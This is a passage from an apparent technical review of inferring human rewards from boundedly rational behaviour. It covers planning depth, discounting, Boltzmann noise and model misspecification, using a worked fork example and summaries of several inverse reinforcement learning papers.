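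The score for each inference was its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward. Log loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. An observer who gives each of four rewards equal probability has a log loss of log 4, or about 1.386.

Their first experiment used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and two actions per state. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible combinations. The robot watched the person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact posterior over these combinations. For every bias except the distorted rewards in the fourth row, at least one strength of the bias let the robot infer the rewards better than it could from optimal behaviour, given enough data. After 30 steps, the robot learned the most from a moderately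 optimistic person.

In the statistical test, Chan and colleagues set each bias to the strength that most helped inference. This favours the biased choosers, because ordinary people's biases will not be chosen to suit the observer. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

### What short-sighted choices reveal

The second setting was a five-by-five grid with ice, holes and two squares with rewards between 0 and 4. A person slid sideways on one in five attempted moves, and falling into a hole carried a penalty of 10. In one layout, the larger reward was worth 4 and the smaller was worth either 0 or 1. A person with full lookahead went around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so her route did not reveal the value of the smaller one. A person with h = 5 went to the smaller reward if it was worth 1 but not if it was worth 0.

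The same thing can happen at Ana's fork. Suppose the observer knows that lunch is worth 10 and wants to know whether the roll is worth 4 or nothing. A full planner will almost certainly turn right either way, so a right turn leaves the probability that the roll is worth 4 at 0.499. If Ana has h = 2, she turns left 98% of the time if the roll is worth 4 and 50% of the time if it is worth nothing. A left turn then raises the probability that it is worth 4 to 0.66, and a right turn lowers it to 0.03.

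A chooser's short lookahead helps an observer learn about near rewards that a better, more distant reward would otherwise hide. It can't help the observer learn about rewards beyond the chooser's planning horizon. Whether short-sighted choices are more informative overall therefore depends on which rewards the observer is uncertain about.

Chan and colleagues' driving experiment is a clear example of the benefit. A simulated driver wanted to merge into the right-hand lane, where two cars were travelling at two thirds of the driver's target speed. The unknown was the weight the driver gave to keeping to the target speed, which had four possible values. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, each lasting a tenth of a second, then took one step and planned again.

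| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimated to true weights | Return from using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars whichever of the four weights applied, and the robot did barely better than guessing. With a horizon of 3 or 5, drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged. The two lower log losses are close to what this split would produce. An observer who can only narrow the four weights down to two has a log loss of log 2, or 0.693. If the observer can identify one weight but can't tell the other three apart, the average is 0.824.

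The last two columns come from a separate method that returns a single estimate. Similarity is 1 when the estimated weights have the right proportions, and a return of 1 is the best possible. These results are probably better than the method would normally achieve, because the researchers started the search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck. The most accurate weights did not produce the best driving, although the difference in return is small.

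A robot that imitated the short-sighted driver might also leave the road. The driver's short-sightedness helps only a robot that infers the reward and knows the planning horizon, as Chan and colleagues' robot did. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, but they did not test this on people.

They also proved that optimal behaviour can reveal nothing about the reward when biased behaviour reveals everything. Their simplest example has one action worth a positive amount and another worth zero. A perfect chooser always takes the first, whether it is worth 1 or 100. A Boltzmann-rational chooser takes it with probability

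1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × reward))

which is different for every reward. With enough choices and a known β, an observer could work out the exact amount. Noise reveals how strong a preference is because weak preferences produce more mistakes, while short lookahead reveals near rewards by removing the far ones from the comparison.

### When inference is worse than the prior

In both the random worlds and the driving task, using the wrong model harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. Chan and colleagues gave the robot a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 10 and let it watch people with other biases. Its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior.

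In the grid example, a person with a planning horizon of four steps or fewer sees only the reward at the bottom and goes there. The Boltzmann robot assumes that she also considered the reward at the top, so it concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. But her choice gives no evidence about the top reward, because she never saw it.

The next table shows the effect of this error at Ana's fork as the average log loss after one choice, if w is equally likely to be 0 or 8. An observer who kept the prior would have a log loss of 0.69.

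| Observer's assumption | Ana looks three steps ahead | Ana looks two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| h = 3 | 0.09 | 2.02 |
| h = 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.26 | 0.77 |

If Ana looks two steps ahead and the observer assumes three, seeing one choice leaves the observer much worse off than having no data. Ana turns left almost every time, so the observer becomes nearly certain that lunch is worthless, which is wrong half the time. Compared with assuming three steps, allowing for both depths makes the inference worse by 0.17 if she looks three steps ahead and better by 1.25 if she looks two. Even then, the observer does slightly worse than the prior when Ana looks two steps ahead, because half of the weight is on the wrong depth.

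### An approximate model of myopia

Modeling Ana's short-sightedness can help the observer even if the model is imperfect. Chan and colleagues found that a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often inferred the reward much better than one that used a Boltzmann model. They also tested robots that assumed the wrong kind of myopia. One assumed a low discount factor when the person stopped after h rounds of planning, and another did the reverse. Both inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann robot.

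Suppose Ana has h = 2, but the observer assumes that she looks all the way ahead with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. A lunch worth 8 then counts for 2 at the fork, which is less than the roll. The observer expects her to turn left 88% of the time if w is 8 and 98% if w is 0. After ten left turns, the observer's odds against w = 8 are 3 to 1, close to the 2 to 1 reached by an observer who does not know her depth. If the observer assumed full lookahead and no discounting, the odds would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

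The approximation has to be short-sighted enough, though. At γ = 0.8, if w is 8, the lunch counts for 5.12 and the observer expects Ana to turn right. Ten left turns then put the odds against w = 8 at about a million to 1.

### What a fitted β can repair

These results need not conflict with the finding of Ghosal and colleagues that a fitted β partly compensates for myopia, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted β with a default of 1, while Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 and compared the result with the prior. A fitted β usually keeps the robot closer to its prior by giving less weight to a biased person's choices. This is better than confidently inferring the wrong preferences.

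Suppose a robot calibrates β by telling Ana how much lunch is worth on each of many trials. She has h = 2, so she turns left 98% of the time whatever lunch is worth. If lunch is worth 0 on three quarters of the trials and 8 on the rest, she takes the better option 74% of the time, and the robot, which assumes she plans at full depth, fits a β of 0.26. It then watches her at a fork where lunch is worth 8, but it doesn't know this. After one left turn, it gives the true value a probability of 0.26, which is much better than the 0.018 it would give at β = 1.

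After ten left turns, the robot's odds against Ana's true preferences are about 37,000 to 1. The robot treats each turn as an independent mistake, so it assigns a very low probability to ten in a row, but Ana makes the same mistake every day for the same reason. Fitting β slows the wrong inference but doesn't reverse it.

The result also depends on the calibration trials. If lunch had been worth 8 on half of them, the fitted β would have been 0, and the robot would have learned nothing from her choices. It would have been right to learn nothing about lunch, and a robot that assumed h = 2 would have learned nothing about lunch either. But that robot could still have learned from her choices about nearer rewards, such as the roll.

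The two groups also measured success differently. Ghosal and colleagues used regret, which penalises a wrong belief only when it makes the robot's plan worse. The other group used log loss, which penalises confidence in a wrong reward even if the plan would be the same.

### How wrong can the discount factor be?

Estimates of people's discount factors vary widely, so a robot that models myopia this way will rarely have exactly the right value. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in γ can matter a great deal. In any world where actions affect what happens next, however close the assumed γ is to the true one, there are true rewards for which the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the truth. Assuming the wrong positive value of β doesn't cause this problem, because the inferred reward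 still ranks all policies correctly.

The result depends on rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose one of Ana's options requires a deposit of 90, which she gets back one step later as 100. With γ = 0.9, the refund is worth 90 to her when she pays, so the deposit doesn't affect her choices. To explain this, an observer who assumes γ = 0.91 will infer that she values the refund at 90 ÷ 0.91, or 98.9, when she receives it. The error of 1.1 is more than a quarter of the value of a roll. If the deposit and refund were ten times as large, the error would be 11, almost three times the value of a roll, and the observer still couldn't detect it from Ana's choices.

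Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a bad case, in which a tiny difference between the assumed and actual behaviour leads to a very large error in the reward. But they had to place the difference at exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under further assumptions, they proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the robot's model of it. For a wrong discount factor, that divergence is at most

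2 × number of actions × largest reward × |assumed γ − true γ| ÷ ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ))

The limit shrinks to zero as the assumed γ approaches the true one, but it can be too loose to rule out much. For example, it is 900 with five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.9.

Their simulations are more informative. A person moved around a grid with lava, a distant goal of unknown value, and a nearer stopping place worth 1. The lower the person's γ, the more they preferred the nearer reward, as at Ana's fork. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually as the person's behaviour moved away from the model. However, the robot had to infer only the goal's value, so the preferences it inferred could not include hidden deposits and refunds.

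Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their bad cases, provided the true reward is still among those allowed. This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the two papers, since a small error in γ is much less dangerous when the designer has good reason to consider only a few simple rewards.

Neither paper's results give much reassurance when planning has a strict cutoff. Hong and colleagues assume that the person's choice probabilities respond at least a little to every unknown part of the reward. When Ana has h = 2, changing the value of lunch does not affect her choices, so the guarantee does not apply.

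### How long the person has been acting

A robot can also infer preferences from the results of someone's actions without seeing the actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that arrives in a room where a person has been walking around a fragile vase. The vase is still intact, so the robot infers that she probably cares about it. To infer this, the robot considers all the ways she could have behaved before it arrived, so it has to assume how long she had been acting.

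Shah and colleagues call this length of time her planning horizon, T. In their model, the person plans up to the end of the period, so T determines how far ahead she looks. Unlike planning depth, T also determines how many opportunities she has had. They varied the T that the robot assumed and measured how much true reward the robot then obtained in several small simulated worlds.

When the assumed T was too short, the robot did worse. If the person has taken only one or two actions, many goals could explain them, so the robot stays uncertain about what she wants.

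When the robot overestimated T, the number of steps the person had been there, it still learned what to avoid but did worse at learning what to do. It learned what to avoid because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that someone is taking care of it. But in one world, the person had put two apples in a basket, and a robot that assumed she had been there for 100 steps concluded that she did not care much about apples, because she could have collected many more in that time.

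This resembles the error at the fork, where a full-depth observer underestimates the value of lunch because Ana passes it by. In both cases, the observer assumes the person turned down a chance that she never had or never noticed. The consequences were mild in Shah and colleagues' simulations, where the robot at worst performed about as well as if it had followed its original instructions. They warn that this may not hold outside small grids, since people often make long plans and a robot may see only part of one.

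### Rewards inferred from real people

All of these experiments on horizons and discounting used simulated people. Kim and colleagues studied real people, in the road-crossing and overtaking tasks where a mixture of depths predicted actions better than full lookahead. They learned one reward assuming a mixture of depths and another assuming full lookahead, then correlated the two over all the actions available in the situations that participants met. The average correlation was about 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for the highway overtaking task.

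Those numbers are below 1 partly because training is random. Retraining the same method from a different starting point gave correlations between runs of about 0.80 to 0.85 for the crossing task and 0.83 to 0.88 for the highway. Changing the assumed depth therefore altered the reward only slightly more than retraining did in the crossing task, and hardly more on the highway.

This effect is much smaller than at Ana's fork, probably because of the leaf values. In Kim and colleagues' model, leaf values let even a person with a short planning depth take later rewards into account. Ana's leaf value at the fork is zero, so she doesn't take the lunch into account. The highway depths were also fairly long, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

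Kim and colleagues first learned the reward with all depths weighted equally, then fitted how the weights change with the situation. This second step improved the predictions without changing the reward. The participants' true preferences are unknown, so the correlations don't show which of the two rewards is closer to them.

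## Estimating depth and preferences together

An observer who doesn't know how far ahead Ana plans can estimate both her planning depth and her preferences from the same choices, as long as those choices come from more than one situation.

Suppose Ana can reach the restaurant by turning right at either of two forks. It is two steps from the near fork and three from the far one. At both forks, a roll worth 4 to her is one step away on the left. As before, her β is 1, her leaf value is zero and she does not mind walking. Over many lunches, she turns right 73% of the time at the near fork and 37% of the time at the far one.

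A full planner who does not discount would make the same comparison at both forks, so no combination of β and w can explain the difference. If Ana instead looks two steps ahead on some days and three on others, she always sees the lunch from the near fork. Her 73% there means w − 4 is 1, so lunch is worth 5. At the far fork, she would turn right on 73% of the days when she looks three steps ahead and on 2% of the others. Her overall rate of 37% there means she looks three steps ahead on about half the days.

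The observer could also assume that Ana plans all the way ahead but discounts future rewards. Lunch then counts for γw at the near fork and γ²w at the far one, and the same two percentages give γ ≈ 0.70 and w ≈ 7.2.

| Model of Ana | Inferred value of lunch | Right turns at near fork | Right turns at far fork | Right turns if the restaurant is one step away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lookahead, no discounting | 4.2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
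| Two or three steps ahead | 5 | 73% | 37% | 73% |
| Full lookahead with discounting | 7.2 | 73% | 37% | 96% |

The last two models fit the observed choices equally well but differ in how much they assume Ana likes the restaurant. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see her choose at a third distance, such as the one in the last column.

### The general procedure

The same steps work for any task in which the observer can compute what a person would do at each depth:

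1. Choose a family of candidate rewards and a set of depths, such as one to ten steps.
2. For each candidate reward, compute the probability of every observed choice at each depth.
3. Give each depth a probability. These probabilities can be the same for everyone, or differ between people or situations.
4. For each choice, average the probabilities from step 2, weighted by the probabilities of the depths.
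5. Adjust the reward and the depth probabilities together until the observed choices are as likely as possible.

If depth can change from one decision to the next, the quantity to maximise is

sum over choices of log(sum over h of P(h) × P(choice | reward, h))

If each person has a single fixed depth, the observer multiplies the probabilities of that person's choices at each depth, then averages over depths, as in the example of the ten left turns. An observer who wants a posterior instead of a single best estimate can put priors on the reward and the depth probabilities.

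The fitted model also gives the probability of each planning depth for a given choice. At the far fork, the probability that the chooser was planning three steps ahead that day is 98% for a right turn and 21% for a left turn.

### Getting every depth from one calculation

Trying many depths could take a lot of computation, since the observer must plan at each one for every candidate reward. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that many planning methods produce the shallower answers while computing the deeper ones. They use *anytime algorithms*, which build each step on the result of the last and can return a usable choice after any step.

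In value iteration, for example, each round starts from the values the previous round produced, so an observer who computes Q₃ already has Q₁ and Q₂. Separate runs for every depth from 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds, but a single run that saves its intermediate values takes 20. In a search tree with many branches, each extra level may take much more computation than the one before, but the observer still has to compute each level only once.

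An observer estimating a discount factor instead of a planning depth has to plan again for each candidate, because computing the values for γ = 0.9 does not produce those for γ = 0.7 along the way.

### Search budgets in mazes, conversation and chess

Jacob and colleagues call their version a *latent inference budget model*. The budget is the number of steps the person's planning method runs. For each decision, the model draws a budget from a distribution specific to the person or to a group of similar people, and the researchers fit these distributions as in the procedure above. They motivate the model with a case much like the two forks, in which an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when it can easily find both, but heads for the blue star when the orange one is harder to find.

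They first tested the model in simulated mazes with five exits, each with an unknown reward. An agent searches as many steps ahead as its budget allows and then estimates the value of every place it could reach. This leaf value is an average of the exits' rewards that gives less weight to more distant exits. The distance ignores walls, so an agent with a small budget may walk towards an exit it cannot reach from that side. The agent then chooses among its first moves with the Boltzmann rule.

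The data came from five such agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The fitted model recovered their budgets almost perfectly. A Boltzmann model with full lookahead and a fitted β showed no significant differences between the agents.

The budget model also predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new situations, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. The comparison favored the budget model because the same model had generated the data, so it had the right planning method and the right formula for the leaf value. The Boltzmann model also did worse than a random guess among four directions, which would be right 25% of the time. It may have made systematic errors, since agents with small budgets often walk away from the exit that a full planner would choose.

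Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to mistakes in the inferred rewards. But the agents chose partly at random, so even the true rewards would not have predicted every move. The paper does not report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, so the experiment shows that the method can recover depth, but not how much it improves the inferred preferences.

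Their other two tests used human data.

| Task | How people were grouped | Comparison model | Its accuracy | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (simulated) | By agent | Boltzmann with fitted β | 20% | 44% |
| Colour game | By skill | Boltzmann with fitted β | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour game | By difficulty | Boltzmann with fitted β | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess | By player's rating | Fitted exploration setting | 43.77% | 44.17% |
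| Chess | By opponent's rating | Fitted exploration setting | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Chess | By time allowed | Fitted exploration setting | 43.61% | 44.15% |

In the colour game, a speaker sees three patches of colour and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker uses the word that fits the patch best. A more careful speaker considers how the listener will understand it, and might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. The budget here is the number of rounds of this reasoning, so it measures how deeply people reason about each other rather than how many steps ahead they plan. The model learned both this budget and how people use colour words.

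The data came from 948 games with 46,994 rounds. A model of purely literal speakers identified the right patch 83.3% of the time, which left little room for improvement. When Jacob and colleagues fitted separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds, accuracy was slightly lower. With the fitted budgets, the model used careful speakers only for the hardest rounds. It represented the least successful players as entirely literal and the better ones as a mixture of literal and careful speakers.

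For chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The researchers used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. A neural network trained on about 6 million human moves suggested likely moves and estimated the value of each position. Without search, the network correctly predicted 42.06% of moves. A fixed search of 100 steps raised this to 43.64%, and letting the budget vary between groups of players raised it to about 44.2%.

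The comparison model for chess was another search model, not a Boltzmann model. It varied how strongly the search favoured moves to which the network already assigned high probability. The gain of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over this model therefore does not measure the advantage of modelling depth over modelling noise.

Fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game, which is some evidence that the budgets measure how much people think. But Jacob and colleagues trained the value network first and kept it fixed while they fitted the budgets, so the budgets could not affect the model's estimate of what players wanted. This hardly matters in chess, since nearly everyone wants to win. In a task where the reward is unknown, this method would leave out estimating the reward, which is what the observer most wants to do.

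### One reward and several discount factors

Yao and colleagues estimate a separate discount factor for each person together with one reward that everyone shares. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same tastes, and at the far fork Ana turns right 37% of the time and Ben 88%. Lunch is then worth about 3.5 to Ana and 6 to Ben after discounting. If its undiscounted value is 7.2, their discount factors are 0.69 and 0.91. If it is 20, they are 0.42 and 0.55. Ben's discount factor is higher in both cases, so the observer can rank the two people without knowing either factor's value.

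Yao and colleagues' algorithms search on two levels. An outer search selects a discount factor for each person, and an inner calculation looks for a reward that would lead people with those discount factors to behave as observed. The results guide the next selection. For three people, checking every combination in steps of 0.01 would take a million inner calculations. The outer search found good solutions within 100 attempts in their simplest domain.

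Yao and colleagues wrote one algorithm for people who never make mistakes and one for noisy choosers. For perfect choosers, they show that picking the reward that maximizes the total advantage of the observed actions over the alternatives can give two people the same discount factor even though they behave differently. With the same reward and discount factor, two perfect choosers can act differently only where their options are exactly tied. The algorithm therefore first finds the situations in which each person's action can be strictly better than the alternatives, then makes the smallest of those advantages as large as possible.

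For noisy choosers, they prove that a common maximum-likelihood method may fail to reproduce the observed behaviour when the discount factors are unknown. One likely reason is that this method uses the discount factor γ twice, both to describe how the person weighs later rewards and to reduce the weight of later choices in the measure of fit. The fit can therefore improve simply because a low γ gives most of the data very little weight. The general procedure avoids this problem by giving every observed choice the same weight.

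All the experiments used simulated people. In one domain, they chose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. With three people in the simplest domain, the first algorithm learned discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. The learned rewards usually worked well in new tasks. The average error was at most 0.04 in every domain except the simplest, where the algorithm for noisy choosers had an error of 0.21.

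Observing more people helped rule out wrong discount factors. When Yao and colleagues gave the observer the exact behaviour of three noisy choosers, no reward could explain all three unless the discount factors were correct. With two people in the simplest domain, every pair of discount factors they tried was consistent with some reward, and about 40% of those rewards worked badly in new tasks. Each extra person adds many observed choices but only one new discount factor, so wrong combinations become harder to fit.

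This works only if people want the same thing. If Ben is no more patient than Ana but likes the restaurant more, the method can still attribute the difference in their choices to patience. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where both rewards and discount factors vary. That case is probably more common outside the laboratory, because people who differ in how far ahead they plan usually differ in their tastes too.

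### Depth that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues model road-crossing and highway driving with a planning depth that changes with the situation, and they estimate a separate reward for each participant. Their method, SC-AIRL, extends *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which alternates between adjusting the reward so that it helps distinguish the participant's actions from a simulated person's and training the simulated person to earn more of that reward. Over repeated rounds, the simulated behaviour approaches the participant's.

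SC-AIRL trains several simulated people at once. They share a reward, but each has its own planning depth and leaf values. For crossing the road, the depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. On the highway, they are 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps of 0.2 seconds each. Once the reward has settled, a small neural network called a *router* learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation.

The table shows how often several models' most likely action matched the participant's, in attempts that the researchers held back from training.

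| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Full lookahead | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture that changes with the situation (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For road-crossing, a fixed depth of 5 steps accounts for 6.1 of the 9.8 points that SC-AIRL gained over full lookahead. On the highway, the best single depth accounts for only 2.5 of 8.9 points. Some of the rest may come from averaging several neural networks, which tends to make predictions less extreme. In one training run on the highway, giving all four depths equal weight everywhere raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%, and the router raised it to 72.0%.

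Direct imitation did better than every model that learned a reward, because it trains only to predict the next action. On the highway, always predicting "no action" would also have beaten every reward-learning model, including SC-AIRL, because participants left the controls alone in 79.4% of the held-back moments. The comparison between the reward-learning models is still useful, but their accuracy is not high in absolute terms.

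SC-AIRL does not estimate depth and reward fully jointly, because the reward is already fixed when the router starts to learn. When Kim and colleagues trained the router and the reward together, accuracy for road-crossing fell from 76.8% to 72.6% in a comparison that used all the episodes for training. They suggest that changes in the router kept altering the target that the simulated people were learning to match. A fully joint estimate is preferable in principle but can be harder to fit.

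The learned rewards can differ from what people actually did. The researchers divided the road-crossing task into ten kinds of situation, according to where the person was and how close the cars were. The reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, but participants waited more often in six of them. This suggests that people wanted to get across and waited because of what might happen next. The standard method with full lookahead found the same preference, so this result does not depend on modelling depth.

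Kim and colleagues describe the learned reward as a summary of a person's values within one environment, and do not claim that it is the true reward. They also supplied part of it themselves by giving simulated road-crossers a known bonus for reaching the other side and a penalty for collisions during training, and simulated drivers a penalty for crashing. The method therefore did not have to infer from behaviour alone that people want to avoid collisions.

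The researchers checked the inferred depths against questionnaires. More anxious road-crossers varied their depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer significant after controlling for task scores. More impulsive drivers increased their depth more when a vehicle was near (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment). The corresponding relationship was weaker and not significant in the road-crossing task, where people tended to plan less far ahead near vehicles. Because the highway estimates were so unstable, these results are weak evidence that the depths reflect something about the person.

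The method takes about four times as much computing time as the standard method because each depth needs its own networks. It takes up to 75 hours per participant for the road-crossing task.

### One horizon for every driver

A much simpler option is to fix one horizon for everybody. Kim and colleagues cite *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024), in which a model with a ten-step horizon predicted drivers' routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon. The ten-step horizon is *receding*, meaning it moves forward with the driver, as Ana's does when she replans after every step.

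In the Google model, the horizon limits how far ahead the computer considers noisy choices. Beyond it, a method that takes less computation finds the best remaining route, so the leaf values are good and the simulated driver's choices still take the whole route to the destination into account. The result is therefore not evidence that drivers look only ten steps ahead. It does suggest that a detailed model of the next few junctions can be enough to predict routes, which matters when the road network covers much of the world.

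### Temptation and false beliefs

Limited depth is only one systematic cause of mistakes, and the same procedure can include others. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers preferences together with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. One simulated person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. An observer who assumes consistent planning would conclude that the first person prefers doughnuts and struggle to explain the second person's detour.

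In the model of Evans and colleagues, both people may prefer the café from a distance but find doughnuts hard to resist up close, which only the second person foresaw. Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret similar behaviour, and their judgements broadly agreed with the model's inferences. This supports the model as an account of how people understand one another, but it doesn't establish that the inferred preferences are correct.

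Each additional explanation makes some choices less informative. At the original fork, where w is either 0 or 8 and h is equally likely to be 2 or 3, a left turn lowered the probability that Ana likes the restaurant from 0.5 to 0.337. If there is also a 20% chance that she wrongly believes the restaurant is closed, the left turn lowers the probability only to 0.378, because she may have looked far enough ahead and wanted the lunch but thought she could not have it.

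### Planning in bursts

Most of the models so far treat each action as a separate decision, but people often make a plan, carry out several steps, and think again only when the plan runs out. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this behavior. The simulated person draws a random search budget, searches until it is used up, follows the best partial plan found, and then draws a new budget.

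To infer the person's goal, the observer keeps many hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. Every observed action raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it. The observer needs to simulate new planning only for hypotheses whose plan has run out, so the method can follow the person's actions as they happen.

The length of the bursts affects how much each action reveals. Suppose Ana's search finds a bakery five steps away and stops before reaching a better restaurant. Her next five steps all carry out the same plan. An observer who treats them as five separate decisions will count the same oversight five times and become far too confident that she prefers the bakery.

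The model can also explain mistakes that a person cannot undo. In one of its test domains, people collect gems from behind locked doors. Someone who plans only a short way ahead may use her only key on the wrong door and then be unable to reach the gem she wants. A Boltzmann observer who assumes full lookahead and a high β would nearly rule out that gem as her goal, since someone who wanted it should have saved the key.

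*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of error to this approach. A person may confuse the goal with something similar or carry out an unintended action. The researchers asked people to judge others' goals in the gem puzzle and a block-stacking task, and their model matched those judgements better than the alternatives did. Like Evans and colleagues' comparison, this one tests the model's agreement with human observers.

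Both of these papers infer which of several goals a person is pursuing rather than how much she values each one, which is harder to infer. An observer can often work out that Ana is heading for the restaurant but not whether lunch there is worth 5 or 7.2 to her.

### Learning how a person plans

All of these models require the researcher to decide in advance which mistakes are possible. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to predict a person's actions from a map and a reward. The network could in principle learn any way of planning from the data, including short lookahead. They then looked for the reward that made the network's predictions match the person's behaviour.

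The network needs extra information or assumptions, because a strange planner with one reward can make the same choices as a sensible planner with another. In one version, the researchers supplied some tasks where the true reward was known. In the other, they assumed that people plan nearly optimally and started with a network that imitated an optimal planner.

In tests with simulated people, learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, and using it in place of an exact planning method lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that a compromise between assuming specific biases and learning everything from data was likely to work best for the time being. A model with an unknown planning depth is one such compromise, because the researcher specifies how planning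 works except for its depth, which is learned from data.

### When a short horizon fits best for the wrong reason

A model with a short horizon can predict a person's choices better than one with a long horizon, even if the person plans far ahead. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) attributes this to overfitting, or learning accidental features of a small sample. With a long horizon, the reward at one place affects predicted choices at many others. If the observer has seen only a few choices, a mistake in the estimated reward at one place can therefore spoil predictions in situations the observer never saw.

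Their main theorem limits how much reward a robot loses if it learns from N observed choices and plans with an assumed discount factor, when the person's true discount factor is higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

2R ÷ (1 − assumed γ)² × √(log(S × M ÷ 2δ) ÷ 2N) + R × (true γ − assumed γ) ÷ ((1 − true γ) × (1 − assumed γ))

where R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states and M is the number of policies that could be optimal under the assumed γ. The first term comes from having too little data, and it grows as the assumed γ rises. The second comes from using the wrong γ, and it shrinks to zero as the assumed γ approaches the true one. The best compromise may therefore be lower than the truth.

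The formula is of little use for estimating how large the effect is. With 100 observed choices, 100 states, rewards of at most 1, a true γ of 0.99, an assumed γ of 0.9 and δ = 0.05, its upper limit on the loss is at least 127, but no policy could lose more than 100. Xu and colleagues also argue that M rises from 1 at γ = 0 to an enormous number as γ approaches 1. The starting value of 1 is correct only if, in every state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under all the candidate rewards. If that action can differ between candidates, even a model with γ = 0 can explain any fixed pattern of behaviour.

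Their simulations give more convincing evidence. The simulated people planned with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 in four kinds of grid world, and the researchers inferred their rewards using two standard algorithms and a range of discount factors. They measured error by counting the states in which the learned policy and the person chose different actions. For both algorithms and every amount of data they tried, the best discount factor was below 0.99.

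The best horizon was long when data was very scarce, because a long horizon helped the algorithm apply what it had learned to places it had not seen. It became shorter as the data increased, then gradually lengthened again as overfitting became less of a problem.

Xu and colleagues chose the discount factor by cross-validation. For each of 20 candidate values, they inferred a reward from 80% of the observed choices, and they kept the value that best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the person's policy, and consistently better than using the true discount factor. The method is sensible for a robot that only has to act as the person would.

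An observer who wants to know how far ahead the person plans should not use it in the same way, because in these simulations it would describe someone with a γ of 0.99 as more short-sighted than they are. The inferred preferences could then be wrong too. If the observer uses too low a γ for Ana, they have to overestimate how much she values the lunch to explain why she walks so far for it.

The same problem makes it harder to interpret a good fit with a short horizon in human data. In Kim and colleagues' highway study, the best single depth was the shortest of the four they tried. Drivers may really have looked only 2.4 seconds ahead, or the model may have had too little data to use a longer horizon. A change in the fitted depth when people have more time to think is better evidence of planning depth, as long as the observer has similar amounts of data for hurried and unhurried choices.

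## What choices alone cannot settle

More observed choices reduce overfitting, but some uncertainty would remain even if an observer knew exactly how often Ana would choose each option in every situation. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she plans, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including planning depth and biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the planner and the reward. At the near fork, where Ana turns right towards the restaurant 73% of the time, at least four planner-reward pairs fit her behaviour perfectly.

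| Planner | Reward | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: β = 1, sees both meals | Roll 4, lunch 5 | Take her to the restaurant |
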